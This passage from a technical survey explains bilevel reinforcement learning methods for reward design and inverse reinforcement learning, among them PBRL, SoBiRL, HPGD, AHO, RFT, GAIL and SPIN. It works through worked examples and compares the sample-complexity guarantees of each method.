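At $\lambda=1$ the plan is as unrealistic as it would be with no penalty. As $\lambda$ grows, the plan approaches the true optimum of €5 and 500 drivers. Shen and colleagues prove more generally that if $G$ always lies between $-C/2$ and $C/2$, setting $\lambda$ to at least $C/\delta$ keeps the policy's shortfall at the penalised optimum below $\delta$.

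The penalty also removes the need for second derivatives. At a toll of €5 and $\lambda=10$, the best plan has 550 drivers, though only 500 would come. With planned traffic held at 550, each extra euro on the toll adds €550 to revenue and increases the penalty by $10\times(550-500)=500$ euros. The net gradient is therefore €50, while the true one is zero. At $\lambda=100$, the plan has 505 drivers and the gradient falls to $505-100\times5=5$ euros. In both cases, the difference between planned and actual traffic gives the €500 that the authority would lose from departing drivers, without a separate calculation of how traffic responds to the toll.

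In reinforcement learning, the corresponding gradient with respect to the reward parameters is

$$\nabla_\phi G(\phi,\theta)-\lambda\Big(\nabla_\phi V\big(\phi,\theta^*(\phi)\big)-\nabla_\phi V(\phi,\theta)\Big).$$

The best response $\theta^*(\phi)$ also changes with $\phi$, but this has no first-order effect on $V$, because the gradient of $V$ with respect to $\theta$ is zero at its maximum. Each $\nabla_\phi V$ is the average discounted sum of the reward's gradient along a policy's trajectories. An algorithm can estimate the difference between the two policies' gradients by running both policies and subtracting one average from the other.

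A large $\lambda$ amplifies noise. At $\lambda=1000$ the two traffic levels differ by half a driver, so miscounting by one driver would shift the gradient by €1,000. In general, the squared error from the penalty shrinks like $1/\lambda^2$, while the squared error from sampling grows like $\lambda^2/B$ for a batch of $B$ samples. Bringing both below $\epsilon$ requires $\lambda^2$ of order $1/\epsilon$ and $B$ of order $1/\epsilon^2$. With about $1/\epsilon$ updates of the reward, the total number of samples is of order $\epsilon^{-3}$, which is the *sample complexity* that Gaur and colleagues proved for a penalty method in 2025. According to *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, their proof also requires the PL condition on the upper-level objective. That is a strong assumption, since it would make every stationary point a global optimum.

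Shen and colleagues propose a second charge, the *Bellman penalty*, which judges the policy one decision at a time. Let $Q^*_\phi(s,a)$ be the total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and let $h$ be the regulariser, such as the negative entropy of the policy. With

$$F_s(\pi)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,Q^*_\phi(s,a)-\beta\,h\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\big),$$

the penalty is the average over starting states of $\max_{\pi'}F_s(\pi')-F_s(\pi)$. The value penalty charges for all the mistakes the policy makes during a task, while the Bellman penalty charges for a single choice followed by perfect play. The Bellman penalty is strongly convex in the policy, so $\lambda$ has to grow only like $1/\sqrt{\delta}$, where $\delta$ is now the tolerance in the Bellman penalty. But it requires the optimal $Q$-function, which is usually the hard part.

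The two penalties are identical for a language model that gives a whole response as one action. Both equal $\beta$ times the average KL divergence of the current policy from the optimal policy for the reward, which follows from the derivation of the closed-form policy. The designer's objective therefore penalises any difference between these two policies.

In each round, PBRL trains one policy nearly to optimality for the current reward, then takes a gradient step on the reward and a second policy. The number of steps grows like $\lambda/\epsilon$, up to logarithmic factors. Shen and colleagues also extend PBRL to two followers who play a zero-sum game, where the penalty adds up what each player could gain by changing strategy alone.

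They tested PBRL on three Atari games, with preferences generated from the true game score. On Seaquest it finished with about the same score as the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues, but trained more steadily. On BeamRider and MsPacman it scored higher. In ten random Stackelberg games with 100 states, both penalties gave the leader more reward than letting each player follow its own gradient.

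### Differentiating the formula for the optimal policy

With an entropy bonus, there is no need to approximate the best response's reaction through a penalty, because the optimal policy has a known form. (An entropy bonus is the same as a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy.) For tasks with many steps, the formula is

$$\log\pi^*_\phi(a|s)=\frac{Q^*_\phi(s,a)-V^*_\phi(s)}{\beta},$$

where $V^*_\phi(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$ and acting optimally. Differentiating both sides gives the change in the policy from the changes in $Q^*$ and $V^*$. Yang and colleagues show that these are easy to sample. The gradient $\nabla_\phi Q^*_\phi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted sum of $\nabla_\phi r_\phi$ along trajectories that start with action $a$ in state $s$ and then follow the optimal policy. One can therefore estimate it with ordinary reinforcement-learning tools by treating the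 reward's gradient as if it were a reward.

The hypergradient then needs only first derivatives:

$$\nabla_\phi G=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\phi U_\phi\big]+\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[U_\phi\sum_t\nabla_\phi\big(Q^*_\phi(s_t,a_t)-V^*_\phi(s_t)\big)\Big].$$

Here $U_\phi$ is the designer's score for the sampled trajectories. For a single response, the sum reduces to the gradient of that response's reward minus the average gradient over responses from the optimal policy. In the example where the optimal policy gives response A 70% of the time at $\beta=1$, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the reward gap is $1-0.7=0.3$ for A and $0-0.7=-0.7$ for B. Implicit differentiation gives the same values.

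Yang and colleagues developed three algorithms from this formula. M-SoBiRL requires a known model of the environment, SoBiRL uses trajectories instead, and Stoc-SoBiRL reduces sampling noise by averaging gradients over successive rounds. Stoc-SoBiRL needs $\tilde{\mathcal O}(\epsilon^{-3.5})$ samples (the tilde means the bound ignores logarithmic factors). All three assume a finite number of states and actions.

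Yang and colleagues tested SoBiRL on three Atari games and three MuJoCo tasks, which are physics simulations of walking or running robots, using 3,000 simulated comparisons for each. SoBiRL beat the 2017 method and PBRL on all six. On five of them, it reached only 66% to 87% of the score of an agent trained on the true reward, though Yang and colleagues describe the two as on a par. It did better on the sixth, Hopper.

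On BeamRider, the 2017 method's reward model predicted preferences correctly about 85% of the time, while SoBiRL's was correct about 54% of the time, where chance is 50%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to exploration, since the second term of the hypergradient drives a search for rewards that lead to better policies. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the objective, which measures how well the reward model predicts preferences and does not include the game score. SoBiRL's reward model may have been tested on harder pairs. But if it really predicted preferences so poorly, then solving the upper-level problem better cannot be why SoBiRL played better, and a designer could not use its reward to learn what people want.

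### Many followers, and policies that miss the formula

A tax authority deals with many households, whose best responses also depend on circumstances it can't control. Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment*, add a random context, such as a household's preferences or the weather, and average the leader's objective over it. Their algorithm, HPGD, draws a context in each round, observes trajectories from a follower that responds nearly optimally, and estimates the hypergradient from the closed-form policy. The leader doesn't need to know how the follower learned.

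HPGD estimates a discounted sum from finite trajectories by ending each one with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step. The chance of including a later reward then falls by the same factor that discounting would apply to it. If the leader can also change the environment, the gradient has an extra term for how the leader's choice alters the probability of reaching each state, weighted by that state's value to the follower.

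Thoma and colleagues also describe a version that needs less computation, for leaders who control the follower's training. It usually stops training early, occasionally continues for much longer, and gives the rare long runs extra weight to correct the average. If full training takes on the order of $K2^K$ steps, the randomised version takes about $K^2$ on average. Ignoring constants, that is 100 steps instead of 10,240 at $K=10$, but the gradient estimates are noisier.

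Their main demonstration is a small grid of four rooms, in which the leader places penalties to steer an agent through a marked cell on its way to one of two goals. HPGD succeeded for the goal that required a detour, while two comparison methods succeeded only for the other goal. One of these had full knowledge of the environment and computed the exact hypergradient, so the noise in HPGD's estimates probably helped HPGD leave a local optimum.

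A neural network usually can't represent the optimal policy exactly, so the formula holds only approximately. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* presents AHO, an algorithm for this case. AHO computes the exponential policy implied by the network's $Q$-function and averages reward gradients along that policy's trajectories. The error in the hypergradient is proportional to the mismatch between the two policies and their derivatives, so taking more samples doesn't remove it.

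AHO needs $\tilde{\mathcal O}(\epsilon^{-2})$ samples, compared with $\tilde{\mathcal O}(\epsilon^{-3})$ for the method of Gaur and colleagues. The improvement comes from removing the large multiplier $\lambda$, which magnifies the noise. A batch of order $1/\epsilon$ is then enough for each of about $1/\epsilon$ updates. AHO also works with continuous states and actions and doesn't assume the PL condition at the upper level.

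### Updating everything at once

Most of these algorithms have nested loops. They train the policy nearly to optimality, update the reward once, and train the policy again. Zeng and colleagues instead update everything in every iteration, in a single loop. They keep two policies: one follows the current reward, and the other follows the penalised objective, so it also takes the designer's goal into account. Each policy has its own *critic*, a running estimate of how valuable each state is, which makes this an *actor-critic* method. In each iteration, each policy takes one action, $a_k$ for the ordinary policy and $\bar a_k$ for the penalised one, and the reward parameters change by

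$$\phi_{k+1}=\phi_k+\zeta_k\Big[\nabla_\phi G+\lambda_k\big(\nabla_\phi r_\phi(\bar s_k,\bar a_k)-\nabla_\phi r_\phi(s_k,a_k)\big)\Big].$$

The update raises the reward for what the penalised policy does and lowers it for what the ordinary policy does. If the two policies behave alike, this part of the update cancels on average.

A single loop works only if the policies keep up with the changing reward, so the reward's step size $\zeta_k$ has to shrink faster than the policies' step size. Zeng and colleagues also let $\lambda_k$ grow and the entropy bonus fade, so that the algorithm approaches the problem without a bonus. Under their schedule, after a million iterations the reward's step size is about 1/250,000 of its initial value and the policies' step size is 1/1,000 of its initial value, while the entropy bonus has only halved.

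If the entropy bonus stays fixed, the method needs $\tilde{\mathcal O}(\epsilon^{-3})$ samples, as many as the nested method of Gaur and colleagues. If the bonus fades, the bound is $\tilde{\mathcal O}(\epsilon^{-10})$, so halving $\epsilon$ multiplies it by 1,024 instead of 8. Zeng and colleagues describe this result as the first proof for the original problem without regularisation.

However, the proof requires an invertible Hessian for every policy and every size of entropy bonus, including zero. The analysis uses softmax policies, whose redundant parameters make the Hessian singular, as in PARL. The Hessian can be singular even after the redundant parameters are removed. Without an entropy bonus, and with two responses whose rewards are 1 and 0, the second derivative is $p(1-p)(1-2p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the better response. This is zero at $p=1/2$.

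Even a repaired theorem would guarantee little in that example. Without a bonus, the optimal policy always gives response A if the reward gap is positive and response B if it is negative. A small change to the gap has no effect on the policy except at zero, where the policy jumps. If the designer cares only about the policy's behaviour, every nonzero gap is a stationary point, including those that produce the wrong response. A fixed bonus avoids this problem because it makes the policy respond smoothly to the reward.

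Zeng and colleagues tested the method on a 10-by-10 grid in which the designer places a goal, and on fine-tuning a language model. In the second test, the upper level fits a reward model to pairwise preferences and the lower level trains a small language model to write tweets with positive sentiment. They report that their algorithm reached a substantially better solution than comparable baselines. This is one of the few direct tests of a coupled bilevel method on text, but positive sentiment is a narrow goal that many very similar tweets could satisfy. The theorems also cover policies stored as tables, not neural networks.

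### Hidden rewards and constrained policies

All the methods so far require the designer to know the follower's reward. This is not a problem in RLHF, where the designer sets the reward, but a road planner doesn't know exactly what each driver values. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) considers a designer who changes the environment and sees only the follower's trajectories. The designer uses IRL to infer the reward and then computes the hypergradient from it.

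Many rewards can explain the same behaviour. Suppose a courier discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. Adding 4.5 to the reward for taking the road to the depot and subtracting 5 from the reward for every action taken there leaves the courier's behaviour unchanged, because the loss comes one step later and $0.9\times5=4.5$. IRL therefore can't distinguish the two rewards. If it returns the altered one, the depot's estimated value will be 5 too low, and a leader deciding how reliably the road should lead to the depot would misjudge how the courier would respond to a change.

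Observing the courier under different conditions resolves this. If the road reaches the depot only half the time, the change that cancels is 2.25 instead of 4.5, so the false reward no longer explains the courier's behaviour. Each of the leader's updates changes the environment and so provides this variation. Kusaka and colleagues prove that when rewards are linear in known features, combining the estimates from sufficiently varied environments removes the bias. With limited data, they also discard directions in which the observations contain too little information. In their experiments, the method performed about as well as one given the true reward, and sometimes avoided local optima where the other method got stuck.

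A limit on the policy, such as a maximum level of harmful output, adds another complication. The designer may then fit both a reward model and a cost model to human judgements of the policy that maximises the reward within the limit. A small change to either model can change which limits restrict the policy, so the best policy may not change smoothly, and there may be more than one best policy.

*Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* therefore defines the designer's objective as the average result of the training algorithm that the designer actually uses, rather than the result of an exact best response. To differentiate this average, it replaces each reward with a random one that has the same mean. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, for example, a reward of 0.4 becomes +2 with probability 60% and −2 with probability 40%. The reward parameters then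 affect training only through these probabilities. The upper-level gradient can therefore be derived as in REINFORCE, with a whole training run in place of a single response, and without differentiating through the run.

This method works even when the solution is not unique or does not change smoothly, but it takes a lot of computation. Each gradient estimate needs at least one training run and sums a random term for every random draw in that run. The bound is $\tilde{\mathcal O}(\epsilon^{-8})$ samples if both levels are solved to accuracy $\epsilon$. The cost limit also holds only on average over training runs, up to a small error, so a particular run can exceed it.

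### Comparing the guarantees

In the table, $\epsilon$ is the target size of the squared gradient. The theorems measure different gradients, and the bounds leave out constants that may be very large, so a better exponent doesn't mean a method is faster in practice.

| Method | Main assumptions | What the designer needs | Proven sample complexity | Largest experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBRL (Shen and colleagues) | Regularised policy, finite states and actions | A nearly optimal policy in each round | None, only about λ/ε iterations | Three Atari games |
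| Stoc-SoBiRL (Yang and colleagues) | Entropy bonus, finite states and actions | Trajectories from any chosen state and action | ε^−3.5 | Atari games and simulated robots, using SoBiRL |
| HPGD (Thoma and colleagues) | Entropy bonus, smooth objective | Trajectories from a nearly optimal follower | ε^−4, as listed by Zeng and colleagues | Four-room grid and a tax model |
| AHO (*Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*) | Entropy bonus, policy close to the exponential form | Trajectories and estimated reward gradients | ε^−2 | Main contributions are theoretical |
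| Single loop (Zeng and colleagues) | Invertible Hessian, PL condition that weakens with the bonus | Two policies and two critics | ε^−3 with a fixed bonus, ε^−10 with a fading one | Small language model writing tweets |
| Constrained (*Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*) | Some policy always meets the limit with room to spare | A simulator that can return to earlier states | ε^−8 | Main contributions are theoretical |
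| Black-box follower (Kusaka and colleagues) | Linear reward, varied environments | The follower's trajectories and control of the environment | No rate, but a proof that the bias cancels | Small discrete and continuous tasks |

Some of these requirements are easier to meet for language models than for robots. A language model can start from any chosen state if it is given a partial response to continue. Fresh human judgements are harder to get. The upper-level gradient in RLHF needs comparisons of the current policy's responses, and the bounds count these like any other samples. Even with a constant of one, a bound of $\epsilon^{-3}$ comes to a million samples at $\epsilon=0.01$. The experiments use simulated judges, which cost almost nothing, instead of people.

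All the rates concern convergence to a stationary point, where no obvious local improvement remains but, as with A-PARL, a much better reward may exist elsewhere. A small gradient also does not always mean that the algorithm is close to a good stationary point. Suppose the designer wants response B, but the current reward is higher for A by 0.847 and $\beta=0.1$. The policy gives B with probability 0.02%, almost the worst possible result. Yet the squared hypergradient is only about $4\times10^{-6}$, because the probability of B is so close to zero that a slightly different reward hardly changes it. A test that requires the squared hypergradient to be below $10^{-5}$ would accept this reward.

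The theorems also don't always identify a good stopping point. Zeng and colleagues bound the gradient at the best iteration, which a designer could find only by measuring the gradient throughout the run. HPGD's bound applies to an iteration chosen at random. PBRL's bound applies to the penalised objective, whose stationary points only approximate those of the original problem.

The experiments are far below frontier scale. The largest language-model test uses a small model and one kind of short text, while Xu and colleagues had already compared PPO with DPO on a 34-billion-parameter model in 2024. The Atari tests use 3,000 comparisons per game, while the HH-RLHF dialogue dataset has 170,000. A nested method would have to train a large language model nearly to optimality before every reward update. The single-loop method avoids that, but it would keep a second policy and a second critic in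 memory in addition to PPO's usual four networks (policy, reference policy, reward model and critic). None of these experiments shows that the extra computation would produce a better assistant than ordinary RLHF with regularly refreshed comparisons.

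## Inverse reinforcement learning as the same two-level problem

The algorithms above need a penalty, a second policy or an approximation because the designer and the policy usually want different things. In inverse reinforcement learning, the two objectives overlap so much that most of this difficulty disappears. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, write the problem for language models as

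$$\max_\phi\;\ell_{\text{IRL}}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi^E(\cdot|x)}\big[\log\pi_\phi(y|x)\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad\pi_\phi=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

The lower level is the usual KL-penalised training, which gives the optimal policy $\pi_\phi$ for the reward $r_\phi$. The upper level is the search for the reward that makes the expert's demonstrations most probable under $\pi_\phi$.

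The upper objective is the SFT loss with the sign reversed, except that the designer can change the policy only through the reward. If the reward can be any function, this restriction excludes almost nothing, because every policy that gives all responses a positive probability is optimal for some reward. The exact solution then copies the expert, as SFT would. Li and colleagues give an example with three responses, a uniform reference policy, a single demonstration and a reward limited to values between 0 and $R$. SFT gives the demonstrated response a probability of 100%. With $\beta=1$ and $R=2$, the bilevel solution gives it 79% and each of the others 11%, but with $R=10$ the demonstrated response gets more than 99.9%. The policy stays moderate because the reward is capped, not because the problem has two levels. Whether such restrictions produce better models than SFT is an empirical question.

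### From feature matching to maximum entropy

Early IRL methods assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(x,y)=w^\top\psi(x,y)$, with unknown weights $w$. For a driver, the features might be speed and distance from other cars. In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng pointed out that a learner can do as well as the expert without knowing the weights. If its average features match the expert's, so does its average reward, whatever the weights are. Their algorithm repeatedly looks for weights under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the widest margin, then trains a new policy on the resulting reward. It stops when the margin is small.

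Many policies can have the same average features. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, which the expert gives 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If the only feature is whether the response is A, every policy that gives A 60% of the time matches the expert's average, including one that never gives B and one that never gives C.

Maximum-entropy IRL, the method that Ziebart and colleagues applied to taxi drivers, chooses the most random of the matching policies:

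$$\max_\pi\;H(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\psi(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^E}\big[\psi(x,y)\big],$$

where $H(\pi)=-\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi(y)$ is the entropy. In the example, this gives A 60%, B 20% and C 20%. The data on this feature give no reason to favour B over C, so the policy treats them equally. Adding a feature for B would recover the expert's 60%, 30% and 10%.

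### The duality with maximum likelihood

No reward appears in the maximum-entropy problem, but one emerges from its constraint. The standard way to solve a constrained problem is to attach a price to each violation, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, and add the cost to the objective. With multipliers $w$, the expression becomes

$$H(\pi)+w^\top\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\psi(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^E}\big[\psi(x,y)\big]\Big).$$

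For fixed $w$, maximising this over $\pi$ is reinforcement learning with the reward $w^\top\psi$ and an entropy bonus. The multipliers are therefore the reward weights. The solution gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{w^\top\psi}$, and substituting it back leaves

$$\log\sum_y e^{w^\top\psi(x,y)}-w^\top\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^E}\big[\psi(x,y)\big]=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^E}\big[\log\pi_w(y|x)\big].$$

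The right-hand side is the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations. The *dual problem* is to find the multipliers that minimise it, which is maximum-likelihood IRL with a linear reward and an entropy bonus.

*Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) proves this duality for tasks with many steps and discounted rewards. Ziebart and colleagues (2008) had given only heuristic arguments for it. The optimal value of one problem is the negative of the other's, though the printed theorem omits the minus sign. In the example with one feature, the best weight is $\log3\approx1.10$, the entropy of the resulting policy is 0.950, and the average log-likelihood is −0.950.

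For linear rewards, the log-likelihood is concave in the weights, so every stationary point is a global optimum. This guarantee and the exact duality with feature matching no longer hold when a neural network computes the reward, but the maximum-likelihood problem can still be posed. With a KL penalty instead of an entropy bonus, the dual of the linear problem is to find the policy closest to the reference policy among those that match the expert's features.

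### The gradient

The closed-form optimal policy gives the log-probability of a demonstration as

$$\log\pi_\phi(y|x)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)+\frac{r_\phi(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z_\phi(x).$$

A demonstration comes alone, so the normaliser $Z_\phi(x)$ doesn't cancel as it does in DPO. Its derivative is nevertheless simple:

$$\nabla_\phi\log Z_\phi(x)=\frac{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|x)\,e^{r_\phi(x,y')/\beta}\,\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y')/\beta}{Z_\phi(x)}=\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot|x)}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y')\big].$$

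The gradient of the whole objective is therefore

$$\nabla_\phi\ell_{\text{IRL}}=\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^E}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\phi}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y')\big]\Big].$$

An update raises the reward of what the expert does and lowers the reward of what the current optimal policy does. Estimating the update requires demonstrations, samples from the policy and ordinary gradients of the reward model. For tasks with many steps, the reward gradient becomes a discounted sum along each trajectory.

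The formula contains no Hessian because $\beta\log Z_\phi(x)$ is the highest value the lower level can reach. As with the value penalty, the derivative of this term includes only the direct effect of the reward. A government that cares about tax revenue can't use this shortcut, because households don't maximise revenue.

Implicit differentiation gives the same result as the formula above, but in more steps. Suppose the expert chooses response A 70% of the time and B otherwise, and the current policy chooses A with probability $p$. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the policy's log-odds is $0.7-p$. The log-odds increase by $1/\beta$ for each unit increase in the reward gap, as calculated earlier from the Hessian. Multiplying the two gives $(0.7-p)/\beta$.

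Because the two levels overlap, maximum-likelihood IRL picks the reward under which the expert comes closest to being optimal. Under the reward $r_\phi$, the expert's policy falls short of the best achievable value by exactly $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the expert from $\pi_\phi$, and maximising the likelihood minimises this shortfall.

### Three responses, step by step

This example uses the same expert, with frequencies of 60%, 30% and 10%, a uniform reference policy and $\beta=1$. Each response has its own freely adjustable reward, so the gradient for each reward is the expert's frequency minus the policy's probability. With all rewards at zero, the policy gives each response with probability $1/3$, so the first gradient is $(0.267,\,-0.033,\,-0.233)$. The table shows gradient ascent with a step size of 1.

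| Updates | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Policy (A, B, C) | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | −1.099 |
| 1 | 0.267 | −0.033 | −0.233 | 43%, 32%, 26% | −0.993 |
| 2 | 0.441 | −0.049 | −0.392 | 49%, 30%, 21% | −0.947 |
| 10 | 0.772 | 0.055 | −0.827 | 59%, 29%, 12% | −0.900 |
| Solution | 0.828 | 0.135 | −0.963 | 60%, 30%, 10% | −0.898 |

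B's reward falls at first because the policy gives B slightly more often than the expert does. As A gains probability, the probability of B drops just below 30%, and B's reward starts to rise. At the solution, A's reward exceeds B's by $\log(0.6/0.3)=0.693$ and C's by $\log(0.6/0.1)=1.792$.

At $\beta=0.1$ the first gradient would be ten times larger, but the gaps at the solution would be ten times smaller, at 0.069 and 0.179. A step size that works at $\beta=1$ would overshoot badly. The size of the learned reward therefore depends on the designer's choice of $\beta$ as well as on the expert's behaviour.

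### Updating the reward and the policy together

The gradient requires samples from the policy that is optimal for the current reward. The older maximum-entropy algorithms computed this policy afresh for every reward, which is manageable on a small map but very slow for a robot with continuous movements. Zeng and colleagues replaced this nested procedure with a single loop in 2022. Each iteration has three steps:

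1. Evaluate the current policy under the current reward, which gives a *soft Q-function*, the expected future reward including an entropy bonus.
2. Improve the policy once, by making the probability of each action proportional to the exponential of its soft Q-value.
3. Sample one expert trajectory and one trajectory from the improved policy, and move the reward parameters by the difference between the two discounted sums of reward gradients.

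The policy is never quite optimal for the reward, so the gradient is slightly wrong. Each iteration shrinks the error in the soft Q-function by the discount factor $\gamma$, but the change in the reward adds some new error. If the reward changes slowly enough, the policy stays close to optimal. For a run of $K$ iterations, Zeng and colleagues set the reward's step size in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$ and prove that the average squared gradient shrinks at the same rate. Reaching an average squared gradient of $\epsilon$ therefore takes on the order of $\epsilon^{-2}$ iterations. They describe this as the first such guarantee for IRL with nonlinear rewards.

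The guarantee assumes that the policy is evaluated exactly in every iteration, so it covers only the number of updates, not the total experience a robot would need. The experiments replace the exact evaluation with a few steps of a standard actor-critic algorithm. The method is still much simpler than the general single-loop algorithm described earlier, because it needs no growing penalty and the expert's demonstrations replace the second policy.

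One reason to learn a reward is that it may still apply when the environment changes. Zeng and colleagues learned a reward from one simulated four-legged robot and used it to train a disabled version, whose movements have different effects. They made the reward depend only on states, since the best actions differ between the two robots. The disabled robot scored 188 when trained on the learned reward, compared with 320 when trained on the true reward. It scored 156 and 130 when trained on rewards from two competing IRL methods, f-IRL and AIRL.

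A reward from IQ-Learn led to a score of about −1. Like DPO, IQ-Learn removes one level of the problem by learning a single Q-function that represents both the reward and the policy. But a Q-function also depends on how the environment responds to actions, so a reward extracted from it may not carry over to an environment that responds differently. This matters less for language models, where appending a token always has the same result.

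### A game with one payoff

Since $\beta\log Z_\phi(x)$ is itself the result of a maximisation, substituting that maximisation into the log-likelihood turns the bilevel problem into a *max-min* problem:

$$\max_\phi\;\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi^E,\;y'\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)-r_\phi(x,y')\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

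The reward designer chooses a reward that widens the gap in reward between the expert's responses and the policy's, and policy training narrows that gap while keeping the policy close to the reference. Both sides act on the same quantity in opposite directions, whereas in a general bilevel problem each side has its own objective, as the toll authority and the drivers do.

In their 2026 tutorial, Zeng and colleagues call this form a surrogate that approaches the original problem as the number of demonstrations grows. When a language model's whole response counts as one action, the two forms agree on any set of demonstrations because the substitution works for each prompt separately.

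The order of the two operations matters because the payoff has no upper limit if the policy stays fixed while the designer maximises. In the three-response example with a uniform policy, every unit added to the reward of A raises the payoff by 0.267, so the best reward would be infinite. The policy's reaction prevents this, since a higher reward for A makes the policy give A more often.

### Demonstrations as winners

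The max-min form leads to an algorithm much like RLHF without annotators. In each round, the current policy writes a response to each prompt in the demonstration dataset. The developer updates the reward model on pairs in which the demonstration is the preferred response and the policy's response is the rejected one. The developer then trains the policy on the new reward with a KL penalty.

Li and colleagues use the exact gradient in the reward step and call the method Reward-learning Fine-Tune (RFT). With $T$ rounds and $K$ reward updates per round, they bound the smallest expected squared gradient by a quantity of order $1/\sqrt{TK}+1/T$. The second term comes from reusing old samples within a round. Their experiments with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy used a single round, so the second term doesn't shrink and the bound stays large however many updates the round contains. With one round,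 the two levels are also uncoupled, as they are in RLHF on a fixed dataset.

The tutorial presents a version with the logistic loss from the Bradley–Terry model, partly because that loss prevents the reward from growing without limit. But changing the loss also changes the solution. If the developer fully refits the reward to pairs of expert responses and responses from the current policy $\pi_t$, the best-fitting reward is

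$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi^E(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}+\text{constant}.$$

This reward measures how much more often the expert gives a response than the current policy does, not how good the response is. In the first round of the example, the policy starts out uniform, the fitted reward gaps are 0.693 and 1.792, and training at $\beta=1$ gives exactly the expert's 60%, 30% and 10%. In the second round, the policy's responses have the same distribution as the expert's, so the fitted reward is the same for all three responses. Training on it with a penalty for moving away from the uniform reference returns the policy to 33% each.

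Smaller reward updates would stop this oscillation, but the policy would settle at 47%, 33% and 19%, still some distance from the expert. RFT's gradient avoids this flaw because it is zero once the policy matches the expert, so the reward stops changing.

### Adversarial imitation

The ratio of expert to policy also appears in *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016. A classifier called the *discriminator* learns to tell expert behaviour from the policy's, and the policy learns to fool it. In the tutorial's notation for text, $D_\phi(x,y)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the model wrote response $y$, and the problem is

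$$\min_\theta\;\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi^E,\;y'\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\log\big(1-D_\phi(x,y)\big)+\log D_\phi(x,y')+\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y'|x)\Big],$$

where the term with weight $\lambda$ rewards randomness.

For a fixed policy, the best discriminator satisfies $\log\frac{1-D}{D}=\log\frac{\pi^E}{\pi_\theta}$, the same ratio as in the refitted reward above. If the policy matches the expert exactly, the discriminator outputs one half for every response. It then contains no information about which responses are better, so it can't be used to train a new policy from scratch. In contrast, the reward learned by maximum-likelihood IRL is $\beta\log(\pi^E/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant. Because the reference policy in the denominator is fixed, this reward still ranks the responses after training.

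This is consistent with earlier work, cited by Zeng and colleagues, which found that adversarial methods usually produce rewards that are of little use for new tasks. Zeng and colleagues add that these methods can be unstable and sensitive to their settings. Given a single expert trajectory in a simulated walking task, GAIL scored 1,113, their own method 4,505 and the expert 5,344. The gap between the two methods was much smaller in a simpler hopping task, where GAIL scored 2,816 and their method 3,122.

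### SPIN

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, reached a similar algorithm from the idea of a model that plays against its earlier self. In SPIN, the main player learns a scoring function $f$ that separates human responses from those of the previous model $\pi_{\theta_t}$, using the logistic loss. The opponent then looks for a policy with high scores, with a KL penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\theta_t}$. The solution has the familiar form

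$$\pi_{\theta_{t+1}}(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\theta_t}(y|x)\,e^{f(x,y)/\beta}.$$

To avoid training two networks, Chen and colleagues restrict $f$ to functions of the form $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\theta_t})$. The best opponent is then the $\pi_\theta$ inside the winning function, so the two steps become one, and the new model minimises

$$\ell_{\text{SPIN}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi^E,\;y'\sim\pi_{\theta_t}}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\theta_t}(y|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'|x)}{\pi_{\theta_t}(y'|x)}\right)\right].$$

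This is the DPO loss with the expert's response as the winner, the old model's response as the loser, and the old model as the reference. The same loss follows from the alternating IRL algorithm if one replaces the reward with its optimal policy and drops the lower level.

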